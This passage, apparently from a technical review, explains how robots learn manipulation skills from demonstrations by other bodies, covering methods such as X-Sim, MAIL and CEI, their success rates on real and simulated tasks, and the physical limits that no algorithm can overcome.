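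No operator has to steer the robot. Across five manipulation tasks in two settings, *X-Sim* improved task progress by an average of 30 per cent over methods that track the hand or rely on ordinary transfer from simulation. It also matched behavioural cloning while needing only a tenth of the data collection time. Task progress includes partial credit for unfinished attempts, so a 30 per cent improvement doesn't necessarily mean 30 per cent more completed tasks.

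Even an object's motion can be infeasible for the learner. If a hand scoops up five pens at once, a gripper that carries one at a time can't reproduce the pens' motion. Rewarding only the final arrangement, as MAIL's search does, would remove this problem but give the learner less guidance along the way. Dan and colleagues chose object motion because it provides a dense signal, with feedback at each moment. A reward for object motion is therefore safest when both bodies can move the objects along roughly the same path.

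### From a gripper to a hand and back

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, transfer demonstrations between robots by matching the surfaces that touch the object. A gripper holds a cup between two pads, and a robotic hand can hold it between the thumb and the other fingers. The method describes each end-effector by points $p_i$ on its finger pads and the directions $n_i$ in which the surface faces at those points. It measures the difference between two such descriptions, $X$ and $X'$, by

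$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{j}\big(\|p_i-p'_j\|-\lambda\langle n_i,n'_j\rangle\big)+\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{j}\min_{i}\big(\|p'_j-p_i\|-\lambda\langle n'_j,n_i\rangle\big)$$

where $N$ and $N'$ are the numbers of points, $\langle n_i,n'_j\rangle$ is largest when two surfaces face the same way, and $\lambda$ sets how much direction matters. For each moment of a demonstration, the method adjusts the new robot's joints to make this difference small. It then replaces the old robot with the new one in the three-dimensional scan of the scene, much as rendered robots replace human arms in edited video.

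Direction was essential for grasping. On four simulated robots, transferred demonstrations picked up a cube 65 per cent of the time with direction and 2 per cent without it. Across all 16 simulated combinations of arm and end-effector, the transferred movements on average opened a drawer in 94 per cent of attempts, picked up a cube in 59 per cent and stacked cubes in 28 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to more and longer contacts, because a copied movement cannot correct a slip. A three-fingered gripper stacked the cubes in at most 9 per cent of attempts. Its joints forced it to hold the cube with its fingertips instead of its pads.

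They also tested the method on a real arm with either a two-jawed gripper or a five-fingered hand. The table gives successes out of 10 for policies trained on transferred data, and for the original robot trained on its own demonstrations.

| Task | Direction of transfer | Transferred | Original robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | Gripper to hand | 10 | 10 |
| Open a drawer | Gripper to hand | 8 | 10 |
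| Put a toy bird in a box | Gripper to hand | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up a cup | Hand to gripper | 6 | 8 |
| Put bread in a bag | Hand to gripper | 9 | 9 |
| Put flowers in a vase | Hand to gripper | 2 | 4 |

The transferred policies succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts and the original ones in 51, so transfer kept about 82 per cent of the performance. The hand's fingers sometimes slipped off the drawer handle, and the thin flower stems slipped from both robots' grasp. Transfer worked about equally well in both directions, but each direction was tested on different tasks. A gripper can do all six tasks, so the results provide little evidence about skills that need five fingers, such as turning a pen within the hand.

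### Where the body sets the limit

A better algorithm can find a different movement for the learner, but it can't add missing joints or fingers. Some physical limits are better supported by evidence than others, and some of the most intuitive examples are not backed by an experiment.

| Limit | Demonstrated | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | An arm with three joints did better when training played down routes that need seven | No useful map exists if the task itself needs the missing joints |
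| Strength | A simulated cheetah with very weak front legs still learned to run from stronger ones | A gripper that is too weak to lift an object needs a stronger motor, not a better reward |
| Number of contacts | One gripper hung up cloth after two-picker demonstrations, while fingertip grasps rarely stacked cubes | One gripper can't hold open a flimsy bag with two handles |
| Touch | Fingers and flower stems slipped in real trials | Touch sensors would let the robot notice a slip and correct it |
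| Speed | A simulated cheetah inherited the slow pace of the hopper it watched | A child can imitate an adult's running but not its speed |

In the DIFF-IL speed experiment, the learner was faster than its demonstrator. A slower learner is often fine, since an object like a pen stays on the table until the robot reaches it, but some outcomes depend on speed. A robot that can't flick its wrist quickly enough won't be able to flip a pancake in the air, even with practice, although it may be able to turn the pancake with a spatula.

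None of these methods has a built-in way to detect that the task is impossible. Given the flimsy bag, MAIL's search would return the one-handed movement that leaves the bag closest to open, and *CEI* would return the closest pose it could find. The remaining distance is a useful warning, but how much is acceptable depends on the task. Bread can land two centimetres from the middle of a bag and still be inside it, but a key that stops two millimetres from its lock can't open it.
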